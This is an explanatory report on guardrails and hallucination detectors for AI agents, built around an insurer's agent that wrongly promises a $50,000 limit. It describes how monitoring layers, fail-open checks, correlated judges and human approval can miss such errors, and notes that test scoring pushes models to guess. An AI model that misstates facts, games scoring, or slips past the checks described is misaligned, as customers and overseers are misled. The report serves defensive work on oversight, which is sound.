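In words: if the damage is water damage, the limit is 5,000. When the agent drafts its message, several language models separately translate the conversation into the same notation. The customer's report becomes a premise, `damageType = WATER`, and the agent's promise becomes a claim, `coverLimit = 50000`. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, then compares them with the rules. Let $R$ be the rules, $P$ the premises and $C$ the claim. If $R$ and $P$ are consistent with each other, the main results are:

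| Result | What the solver finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | $R \land P \land \lnot C$ has no solution, so the claim must be true | "Your limit is $5,000" |
| Invalid | $R \land P \land C$ has no solution, so the claim must be false | "Your limit is $50,000" |
| Satisfiable | Both have solutions, so the claim could be either | "Your limit is $50,000", if the translation left out the type of damage |

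If the premises contradict the rules or each other, the result is "impossible". The solver is mathematically sound, so the result is correct if the translation and the rules are correct. The translation is the weak point because language models do it.

The table's last row shows one way it can fail. If the models don't connect "burst pipe" with water damage, the solver can satisfy the formulas by choosing, say, fire damage, and can no longer prove the promise false. Mismatched units cause similar trouble. In AWS's example, an employee mentions "2 years" of service, but the policy counts months. If the variable's description is vague, the system may not convert the figure or may leave it out. AWS recommends writing the conversion into the description.

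The system does not check text that matches no variable. In an AWS example, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the result can be "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. If the insurer's agent correctly stated the limit and then promised payment by the next day, "valid" could apply only to the limit. The system lists the parts it could not translate, and a deployer who ignores that list will overestimate what was checked.

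AWS uses agreement between the translating models to measure confidence in a translation. If too few of them produce equivalent logic, the system reports the translation as ambiguous. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AWS and North Carolina State University, provides some support for this approach. The researchers sampled repeated translations of logic problems and grouped the equivalent ones. Picking from the largest group worked better than picking at random, but was less reliable when the translations were widely scattered.

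The same study shows how hard exact translation can be. The best small model without training for the task matched the reference logic on 43% of problems at the first attempt, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained for it matched on 44%. Both figures come from small models on a general logic test, so they don't give the error rate of AWS's product. Comparing translations also can't catch a mistake that all the translators make, which a vague variable description could cause.

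AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* adds that the figure applies to unambiguous translations, which excludes the hardest cases to translate. In June 2026, AWS added a tool that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguity (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026).

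The product also doesn't block anything by itself. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the product returns its findings to the deployer's software, so the insurer's developers have to write the code that holds back an "invalid" message.

### Delays, failures and irreversible actions

A blocking check makes the system wait for a result. A parallel check runs alongside the model, which saves time, but it may finish too late to stop an action. OpenAI's toolkit runs input checks in parallel by default, and according to its documentation, the agent may already have used tools by the time a check finds a problem. That may be acceptable for a tool that looks up opening hours, but not for one that sends money.

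Streaming creates the same problem for text, because many chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library lets developers stream text while checks run or hold it until the checks finish. If the text is streamed, the customer may read the $50,000 promise before the check can withdraw it. Amazon's formal checks accept only complete answers, and translation can be slow. The models that Hou and colleagues timed had median translation times of roughly 3 to 17 seconds. A deployer could run a fast filter on each sentence before releasing it, but some sentences, such as "That is your full limit", make sense only with the sentence before them.

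Guardrail checks can also fail to run. A fail-open design then lets the request continue, while a fail-closed design stops it. OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default, which its documentation calls "Fail-Safe Mode". If a check can't run because a developer has mistyped a model's name, for example, the system carries on and returns the same "not triggered" value as it would for a clean result. A dashboard that counted only triggered checks would not show the failure. For sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out or is unavailable.

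The wording of a rule can determine whether an action is allowed or blocked when a fact is missing. In Yu and colleagues' system, a prohibition silently lets the action through, while a precondition blocks it. "Block payments above the limit" and "Allow payments only if they are within the limit" have the same effect when the database returns a limit. If it returned none, the first rule would let the insurer's payment through and the second would stop it.

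If every check failed closed, one faulty filter could shut down the whole claims service, so the choice should depend on the action. The insurer can correct a clumsy sentence in the next message, but may never recover a payment. It could keep streaming general advice when a filter fails, but hold any message that states a limit until a check has finished. Payments should always fail closed. It also helps to prepare and send payments in separate steps, because a mistake can still be reversed before the payment is sent.

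A person can make the last check on the riskiest actions. In OpenAI's toolkit, a tool call that needs approval pauses the task, and the application can store the task's state and resume it after someone has decided. The insurer should run its payment rule again when the task resumes, since the customer's other claims may have used up some of the limit during the pause. An approval should also cover only one attempt. In Yu and colleagues' system, an agent whose action fails must get fresh confirmation before trying again, because the second call may differ from the one the user approved.

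AWS warns that relying mainly on human approval can lead to "approval fatigue". A clerk who gets 200 held payments a day, nearly all of them correct, may start to approve them without looking. The insurer can reduce that number by letting the rule clear routine payments. For the rest, the clerk needs to see the proposed amount beside the limit from the policy database, because the agent's own summary would give the limit as $50,000.

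## How hallucination detectors work

If the insurer's agent writes $50,000 when the policy limit is $5,000, a hallucination detector has to find that mismatch in free text so the insurer can hold back the message before the customer reads it. What a detector can find depends on its inputs. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by the access they need to the model. Black-box detectors use only the model's text, grey-box detectors also use the probabilities it assigned to its words, and white-box detectors use data from inside it. Source documents are a separate input, and the insurer has them because the correct limit is in the policy.

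### Checks against supplied documents

A document check tests faithfulness. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2026), in *Deepchecks*, describe the version that their company sells:

1. A small language model picks out the factual statements in the answer.
2. A search finds the source passages most relevant to each statement.
3. Another small model classifies whether those passages entail the statement, meaning that it must be true if they are.
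4. The software averages the results into one score for the answer.

Splitting the answer matters because a single sentence can mix true and false information. *FActScore* (2023) breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and scores the text by the share that a chosen source supports:

$$f = \frac{\text{number of supported facts}}{\text{number of facts}}$$

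Suppose the agent's message to the customer makes four claims:

| Claim in the message | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Your policy covers water damage | Covers water damage | Supported |
| That includes burst pipes | Lists burst pipes | Supported |
| Your limit is $50,000 | Limit of $5,000 | Contradicted |
| Your cover runs until 31 December | Ends 31 December | Supported |

The message scores 0.75. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same proportions in an example and flags the answer because it falls below a threshold of 0.85. At that threshold, the check catches the $50,000 promise only because the message is short. If the message included three more correct statements, for example about the address or the claim number, it would score 6/7, or 0.86, and pass.

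According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), one of the method's basic assumptions is that every fact has equal weight. This works poorly when one number in a message matters more than everything else. The insurer could instead flag any answer with even one unsupported claim, as the faithfulness formula of Valjakka and colleagues does, but it would then also hold up messages over harmless remarks about frozen pipes.

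Weights are another option. In Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, a claim backed by a tool's output counts for more than one that the model inferred. Leaving out a category for compatible alternative explanations, the score is

$$S = \frac{G}{G + U + \rho X}$$

where $G$, $U$ and $X$ are the total weights of the supported, unsupported and contradicted claims, and $\rho$ is a number from 0 to 1.

Kamelhar calls ρ a contradiction penalty, but ρ cannot exceed 1, so a contradicted claim never lowers the score more than an unsupported claim of the same weight. When ρ is below 1, the contradicted claim lowers the score less. With equal weights and ρ at 0.5, the insurer's message scores 3/3.5, or 0.86, which is above the 0.80 at which Kamelhar's system passes a report unchanged. If the policy had given no limit, the message would have scored 0.75 and gone back for rewriting. An insurer that used this formula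 would need a separate rule for contradicted amounts.

Many systems use a natural language inference (NLI) classifier to decide whether a passage supports a claim. Developers train it on pairs of texts to label the second text as entailed by the first, contradicted by it, or neither. A well-known classifier for this work is Vectara's HHEM, which Kamelhar describes as a fine-tuned model that compares a text with its source and labels the text as hallucinated or not. Such classifiers are usually far smaller than the model that wrote the answer, so they are cheap to run. Other tools, including the open-source framework RAGAS, prompt a large general model to do the same job, which costs more.

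Once software has found a number in the message, it can check the number without a language model. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, a paper from the software company FlowX.AI, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe checks that search the source document for each extracted value. An exact search for "$50,000" in the customer's policy finds nothing, which they regard as the strongest possible sign of a hallucination. Their system can also use a fuzzy search, which tolerates differences in formatting but could miss this error. One common measure of similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two strings. By that measure, "$50,000" and "$5,000" are 92% alike.

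The insurer should therefore convert both amounts to numbers before comparing them. It also has to check the label beside each number. If the policy covers fire damage up to $50,000, an exact search for that amount will find a match even when the answer is about another kind of damage. Răduță and colleagues give a lower score to a value that appears in the wrong role. They also test arithmetic, such as whether the items on an invoice add up to its total.

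One kind of document check runs before the model writes anything. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question. If the search has returned only the page on fire damage, the system can search again or decline to answer instead of letting the model guess.

Checking the finished answer takes longer. According to *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), software often has to wait for complete sentences before it can extract claims, and slow searches add to the delay. Each claim then needs its own search and classification, so long answers take more work to check than short ones.

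Document checks are designed to compare an answer with a document, so they pass answers that accurately repeat the document's errors. If the policy store still holds a customer's old limit, an answer that repeats it gets a perfect score. The same happens when retrieval fetches another customer's policy and the check reuses that passage, so the check should look up the correct policy separately. Document checks also miss omissions. *FActScore* measures whether the statements in an answer have support, not whether the answer left anything out, so a message that gives the right limit but doesn't mention that the customer pays the first $1,000 could still score 100%.

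### Agreement between repeated answers

A deployer without a reference document can ask the model the same question again. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, based a detector on the idea that a model will state a fact consistently if it has learned it, while invented details will change from one answer to the next. It works like this:

1. The software sends the original prompt to the model again, 20 times in their experiments. It uses a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are.
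2. It compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer.
3. It averages the results into a score for the sentence, from 0 (every new answer agrees) to 1 (none does).

SelfCheckGPT tests five ways to compare an original answer with new answers to the same prompt, including an NLI classifier and a count of word sequences. In the easiest to follow, a language model gets one new answer and one sentence from the original, and replies whether the new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The test passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one passage meant generating 20 new answers and making about 160 comparisons.

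Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sort whole answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, then gives the score. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$,

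$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Their main version weights the answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them. The version above needs only text, and they found it worked about as well.

Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of ten answers that fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1:

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The score is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers that all match would score 0, and ten that all differ would score 2.30. Deployers can best choose a threshold by using labelled examples from their own system.

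Now take the insurer's sentence, "Your limit is $50,000". Suppose the software puts the customer's question and the policy passage to the model ten more times, with the agent's tools switched off so that it doesn't prepare ten more payments. If every comparison is correct, three possible outcomes would score as follows:

| Ten new answers | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT score for the $50,000 sentence |
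|---|---|---|
| Seven give $5,000, two give $50,000, one gives $500 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| All ten give $5,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All ten give $50,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, both scores suggest a problem. But semantic entropy would also be 0.80 if the agent had sent the correct limit, because it measures how much the answers to a question vary, not whether the one the customer received differs from the rest. This limitation matters more in the middle row, where the $50,000 was a one-off slip. SelfCheckGPT gives the sentence the worst possible score, but semantic entropy shows no problem because the ten answers it compares match.

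The insurer could fix this by including the sent message in the comparison. Farquhar and colleagues do this for longer texts. They split the text into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collect three new answers to each question. A sent message of $50,000 and three new answers of $5,000 would score 0.56.

Neither method can catch the error in the bottom row, because a model that repeats the same false statement ten times passes any test of consistency. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to detect only "confabulations", errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The insurer's agent could easily make a consistent error. If retrieval fetched a neighbour's policy with a $50,000 limit, all ten answers would probably repeat that figure.

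Ganesh and Shokri (2026) write in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 new samples all have the same meaning as the original. They counted these errors on two sets of quiz questions, using open models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones. On such questions, a check that compares repeated answers could therefore catch fewer errors from a better model.

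Comparing repeated answers can also cause false alarms when some answers give more detail than others. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method wrongly predicted a confabulation. An AI insurance agent that sometimes writes "$5,000" and sometimes "$5,000 for water damage" could trigger the same mistake.

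The software can keep the delay short by requesting the new answers in parallel, even before the original is finished, but the insurer still pays for each new answer.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A single answer also contains some evidence of uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and then selects one. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "Lionel Messi is a". If the name appeared many times in the training data, the model will give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities are likely to be spread over many jobs, and the model's choice may well be wrong.

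If $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th token in a sentence of $J$ tokens, two simple scores are

$$\text{average} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \ln p_j \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j \,(-\ln p_j)$$

Perplexity, a common detector score, is $e$ raised to the power of the average.

The choice between the average and the maximum matters for the insurer. Suppose the sentence about the limit has ten tokens, and the model gave nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the one that set the amount a probability of 0.2. The average negative log-probability is only 0.17, because the nine likely tokens pull it down. The maximum is 1.61, and it identifies the token that set the amount as the doubtful one.

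These scores require almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the probabilities anyway. But a low probability can also reflect a choice of wording. For example, a model may split the probability between "limit" and "maximum" even when it assigns a very high probability to the amount. The method cannot detect errors to which the model assigns a high probability, and these often include numbers copied from the wrong policy.

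When a provider doesn't return token probabilities, a deployer can run the text through an open model and use that model's probabilities, but those measure a different model's uncertainty. Manakul and colleagues found that this worked noticeably worse. Parchiev and colleagues left uncertainty scores out of one of their tests because the signals from a substitute model matched the original's poorly.

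The software can also prompt the model to rate its own confidence. Li and colleagues ask for a number between 0 and 1, which takes one very short extra call. In a related method, P(True), the software prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. In both methods, the score comes from the same model that made the error. Răduță and colleagues warn that models often state high confidence in fabricated values. For example, an agent that has misread the policy may report 0.95 for the $50,000 limit.

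### Probes

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These are its activations, or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that developers train to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true or false. A simple linear probe computes

$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

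An early example is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they built it. They ran statements labelled true or false through two open 32-layer models and recorded the activations from five layers in the upper half. They then trained a small neural network on each layer's activations to tell true statements from false ones. To check that the networks had not just learned the subject matter, they trained them on five topics and tested them on a sixth.

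SAPLMA produces one result per statement. The probe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) scores every token as the model writes it, then gives each name or other entity the highest score among its tokens. Software could use such scores to stop a streamed reply partway through. Probes are attractive mainly because, once trained, they add very little computation and can produce scores before a sentence ends.

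Developers can train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids repeated sampling once the system is running. But the probe learns to predict disagreement among sampled answers, so its training doesn't teach it to detect errors that the model makes every time.

A probe only learns the patterns that separate its training examples, and those may not hold for new text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, put their words in an unusual order or translated them into French and Spanish. True and false statements became harder to separate, even with new probes trained on the altered text, which suggests that the models' activations were at fault, not just the original probes. Customers who report burst pipes write differently from the examples in a test set, and some write in a second language. A probe also can't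 find evidence that the model never had, such as a policy change that isn't yet in the document store.

A more basic obstacle is that the insurer usually cannot run a probe on a closed model. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the insurer reaches it through an API, an interface through which programs exchange requests and replies. The API returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but usually not the activations that a probe needs. The provider could run a probe on the model itself.

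The customer can run the finished text through an open model and probe that model instead. Tan and colleagues combine the two kinds of probe when the original model is open as well:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\, s_{\text{original}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

Here each $s$ is a probe's error score, and the researchers choose the weight $\lambda$ using labelled examples. Adding the second model improved detection of self-consistent errors, apparently because different models tend to make different ones. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. For a closed model, only the second term is available. It may catch a repeated error that the open model does not share, but it does not measure how uncertain the closed model was.

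### Model judges

A model judge can perform a document check if its prompt includes the policy. It can follow more complicated wording than a small classifier and give a reason for its verdict. But its verdicts depend on its instructions, and Gerner and colleagues note that judges can favour documents near the start of a list.

Without the policy, a judge can rely only on its training. It can detect nonsense in a message about a burst pipe, but it can't check this customer's limit, and $50,000 is plausible.

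Search gives the judge some evidence. Manakul and colleagues describe the usual stages of automated fact-checking, in which the system picks out claims, retrieves evidence for each and predicts a verdict. This can catch a false claim that a model would repeat every time, provided that a reliable source contradicts it. But the check is only as good as the source, and a web search won't find a private insurance policy. It might find the insurer's brochure, which gives a standard limit that doesn't apply to this customer. The insurer would also have to keep personal details out of the search terms.

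Each claim can require several searches and model calls, which makes this the slowest method here for a long answer.

A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Răduță and colleagues describe the case where retrieval fetches a wrong but convincing passage, and both the model and the judge accept it. Using a judge from another company helps with mistakes that come from one model's training, but not when both models read the same wrong passage.

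### Every answer or only a sample

For a busy deployer, the main difference in cost is whether a detector needs new text from a large model. The insurer's options compare roughly like this:

| Method | What the insurer must have | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching amounts | Policy records | A database lookup |
| Small entailment classifier | Policy passages | One run of a small model per claim, after claim extraction |
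| Token probabilities | A provider that returns them | Almost none |
| Probe on the original model | The model's activations | Almost none, after training |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One short model call |
| Judge with documents | Policy passages | One or more calls to a large model |
| Repeated answers | Text only | Typically 5 to 20 new answers, plus comparisons |
| Judge with search | A suitable source to search | Searches and model calls for each claim |

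Li and colleagues timed many of these methods with a small open model on a single processor. For batches of up to 100 examples, scoring by token probability took an average of 4.5 seconds, while semantic entropy, with five new answers per question, took 444 seconds. The ratio will differ on other hardware, but the extra time always comes from generating the new answers, which added about 224 tokens per question in this test. Scoring by token probability requires no additional text.

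The insurer can therefore match amounts and run a small classifier on all of its 100,000 monthly requests. It can add token probabilities if the provider returns them, or a probe if it switches to an open model. Generating ten repeated answers per request would add a million answers a month. Doing this for a 1% sample would add 10,000, which is more realistic but would protect few individual customers. Using judges that search is also more realistic on a sample, with the same drawback.

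Some insurers might prefer to run a cheap detector on every message and send only the doubtful ones to an expensive judge. This saves money, but errors that the detector misses never reach the judge. For messages that state a limit, approve a payment or reject a claim, it makes more sense to run the judge every time, whatever the detector's score.

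## What arithmetic and proofs say about the limits of checking

If the insurer holds every message that a detector flags, a clerk has to read each one. The share of those messages that actually contain errors depends as much on how often the agent is wrong as on how good the detector is.

### Rare errors and false alarms

If 2% of 10,000 answers are hallucinated, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 180 of the 200 hallucinated answers and misses 20. It also flags 980 of the other 9,800 answers. Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are correct, so precision is about 16%.

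If 20% of the answers were faulty, the same detector would flag 1,800 faulty answers and 800 sound ones, and precision would be about 69%. In general, for a base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

The insurer's $50,000 promise is far rarer, occurring in 20 of 100,000 requests. If that were the only fault, the detector would catch 18 of the 20 and raise 9,998 false alarms, so about one flag in 556 would be correct.

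A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the 2% example, a clerk who reads the flagged answers finds a fault in about one in six, compared with one in 50 if the clerk reads answers at random. The answers that pass have an error rate of 0.23% instead of 2%. But five false alarms for every real fault could cause the approval fatigue that AWS warns about.

The formula also holds recall fixed, which may overstate how well detectors perform. If a better model stops making the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones could be harder to detect as well as rarer. Controlled tests can measure how much the performance of real detectors drops at low base rates.

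### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose the insurer can run this detector at three thresholds, and that reviewing an answer costs $5 and always catches a fault. The total cost is the cost of the reviews plus the cost of the faults that get through. For 10,000 answers with 200 faults, it comes to this:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Faults missed | Answers to review | Total if a miss costs $20 | Total if a miss costs $500 | Total if a miss costs $45,000 |
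|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 2% | 60 | 336 | $2,880 | $31,680 | $2,701,680 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 20 | 1,160 | $6,200 | $15,800 | $905,800 |
| Low | 97% | 30% | 6 | 3,134 | $15,790 | $18,670 | $285,670 |
| No detector, review everything | – | – | 0 | 10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 14 more faults but adds 1,974 reviews, or 141 for each extra fault, which is too much work to prevent a $500 mistake. If a mistake costs $45,000, even the low threshold is a bad choice, because its six misses cost far more than having clerks read everything. The insurer's rule that compares each payment with the policy limit costs even less than that full review.

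If the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the insurer can skip the table. It should review an answer when the chance of a fault is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed fault. That threshold is 1% when a missed fault costs $500 and 25% when it costs $20.

### Why a published hallucination rate is not a base rate

To use any of this, the insurer needs to know how often its own agent is wrong. Published rates vary widely between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

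That doesn't mean 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate's denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, so it answered about 5% of all the questions incorrectly. Argon answered 48% correctly and about 2% incorrectly.

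A model can even have a higher hallucination rate than another and give fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 with 79% correct, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore roughly 57%. Opus 5.5 had a lower rate of 50%, but with a net score of 48, it answered about 17% of all questions wrongly.

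The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15% in September, before the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Companies also report very different rates for the same model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. Artificial Analysis measured about 50%. The precision formula gives a precision of 16% for a base rate of 2%, and 90% for a base rate of 50%.

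Neither number applies to an agent that has the customer's policy in its prompt, so the insurer has to label a random sample of its own answers. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the base rate. If reviewers find 10 faults in 500 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 1% to 3.6%, and the detector's precision could be anywhere from 8% to 25%.

### Checks at every step

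An agent multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If a guardrail checks every step of a task and has a false positive rate of $f$ per step, the chance that it interrupts a sound task of $n$ steps at least once is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

provided that its errors are independent. With a rate of 2%, it would interrupt 18% of sound 10-step tasks, 45% of 30-step tasks and 87% of 100-step tasks. To interrupt only 5% of sound 30-step tasks, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.17% per step.

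Errors may well not be independent. A classifier that misreads one customer's way of writing could raise a false alarm at every step of that customer's claim and none on other claims. In the extreme case, all the false alarms would fall on the same 2% of tasks. A company can check whether its false alarms cluster this way by counting interrupted tasks as well as interrupted steps. Measuring the false positive rates of actual guardrails requires controlled tests.

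Precision is also lower when a guardrail checks each step, because faulty steps are rarer than faulty tasks. Suppose 2% of 10,000 thirty-step tasks contain one faulty step each. A guardrail with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would catch 180 of the 200 faulty steps but also flag 5,996 of the 299,800 sound ones. Its precision would be 3%, even though its false positive rate is a fifth of the earlier detector's.

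The harm from an interruption depends on the response. If the guardrail sends the agent an explanation and it tries again, the customer may notice only a short delay. If a clerk has to review every flag, nearly half of the sound 30-step tasks stop. This is another reason to reserve text-reading checks for the few steps where a mistake would be serious.

### When two checks miss the same error

A second check seems to offer a way around the weaknesses of the first. Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of faulty answers. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they fail on the same answers, 10% get past both and the second layer adds nothing. For a miss rate $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the misses,

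$$\text{share missed by both} = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, exactly halfway between those two cases.

Extra layers also add false alarms. The earlier example had 10,000 answers with 200 faults. If both layers have an independent false positive rate of 10% and either can hold a message, the second layer catches 18 more faults and adds 882 false alarms. If the insurer holds only messages that both layers flag, precision rises from 16% to 62%, but missed faults rise from 20 to 38.

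A judge built on the same model as the agent may be close to the case where both layers fail together. If the model learned something false in training, the judge is likely to accept it too. If the model never learned a fact, the judge has nothing to compare the agent's guess with. If the policy has an ambiguous sentence about "the limit", the judge may misread it the same way. The judge is more likely to catch one-off slips. When the agent accidentally writes $50,000, a judge that sees $5,000 in the policy has a narrower task than the agent had, and there is no particular reason to expect it to make the same slip.

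Using a different model should reduce the overlap in mistakes, and Tan and colleagues' comparison of Qwen and Llama supports that. But a model that makes different mistakes may still be a poor judge. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 evaluation in which language models did poorly at finding errors in other models' responses.

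The insurer can measure the overlap by running the second check on faults that the first check missed. The share of these faults it catches shows how much the second check adds. Its recall could be 90% on all faults but far lower on these.

### Why base models produce errors

There is a mathematical reason to expect a model to have trouble recognising the false statements it generates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a link between generating false statements and failing to recognise them for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text.

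They divide all plausible outputs into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Then they turn the model into a classifier. Half of its test examples come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts an output as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If the classifier gets a share $q$ of these examples wrong, the model's own error rate satisfies

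$$\text{error rate} \ge 2q - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted outputs and their total probability in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes this gap small.

Part of the proof is simple. The model assigns a probability above $1/|E|$ to every error that the classifier accepts, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model must produce those errors more than a tenth of the time.

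Birthdays make a good example because they follow no pattern. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.5%. If the classifier gets 10% of its examples wrong, a perfectly calibrated base model makes errors at least 19% of the time. Another theorem in the paper shows that, for arbitrary facts, the floor on the error rate is roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20%, the model is perfectly calibrated and there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, the full formula gives a floor of about 18%.

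These theorems do not show that a deployed system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that avoids it by using a database of answers and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The insurer could handle questions about limits similarly. The bound is also weak when the answer is in the prompt. If a model can reliably tell that $50,000 contradicts the policy passage, $q$ is close to zero and the floor disappears.

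The earlier proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* covers less than the title suggests. It does not include prompts, and *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in the proof's framework is anything that the source of the training documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. This definition poorly suits an insurer that wants to know whether a promise agrees with a policy.

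For models that have had further training, Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored creates an incentive to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the same reason for subtracting points for wrong answers in AA-Omniscience. The gap between Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with the idea that developers can influence how much a model guesses.

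Document search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model trained to do well on such tests may still do so when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A deployer can choose $t$ by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the agent should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

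### Why a detector needs examples of errors

Karbasi and colleagues ask whether software could detect hallucinations at all. Their setup has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector has the list but isn't told which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it settles permanently on the right answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

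This is provably possible exactly when a learner could work out the real world from true statements alone. Computer scientists have studied that problem since the 1960s, and for most infinite lists of possible worlds, a learner can't solve it.

An invented case shows why. The kinds of damage are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The insurer covers either only the first $n$ kinds, for some unknown $n$, or all of them. The language model states that the insurer covers all of them.

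1. The detector sees "kind 1 is covered" again and again. This is the whole truth if $n = 1$, so it must eventually answer that the model hallucinates.
2. Then it sees "kind 2 is covered" again and again. If $n = 2$, the model still hallucinates, so the detector must eventually give that answer again.
3. The same happens with kind 3, kind 4 and every later kind.

Over the whole sequence, the detector sees that every kind is covered. The language model was right, but the detector has accused it infinitely many times and never settles on the correct answer. (The paper's own illustration, in which each world is the set of multiples of one number, is mistaken. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the world. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.)

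One labelled error, such as "kind 7 is not covered", would have settled the matter. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is always possible if the detector eventually receives every possible statement, correctly labelled true or false. The detector only has to check whether the model would produce any statement labelled false.

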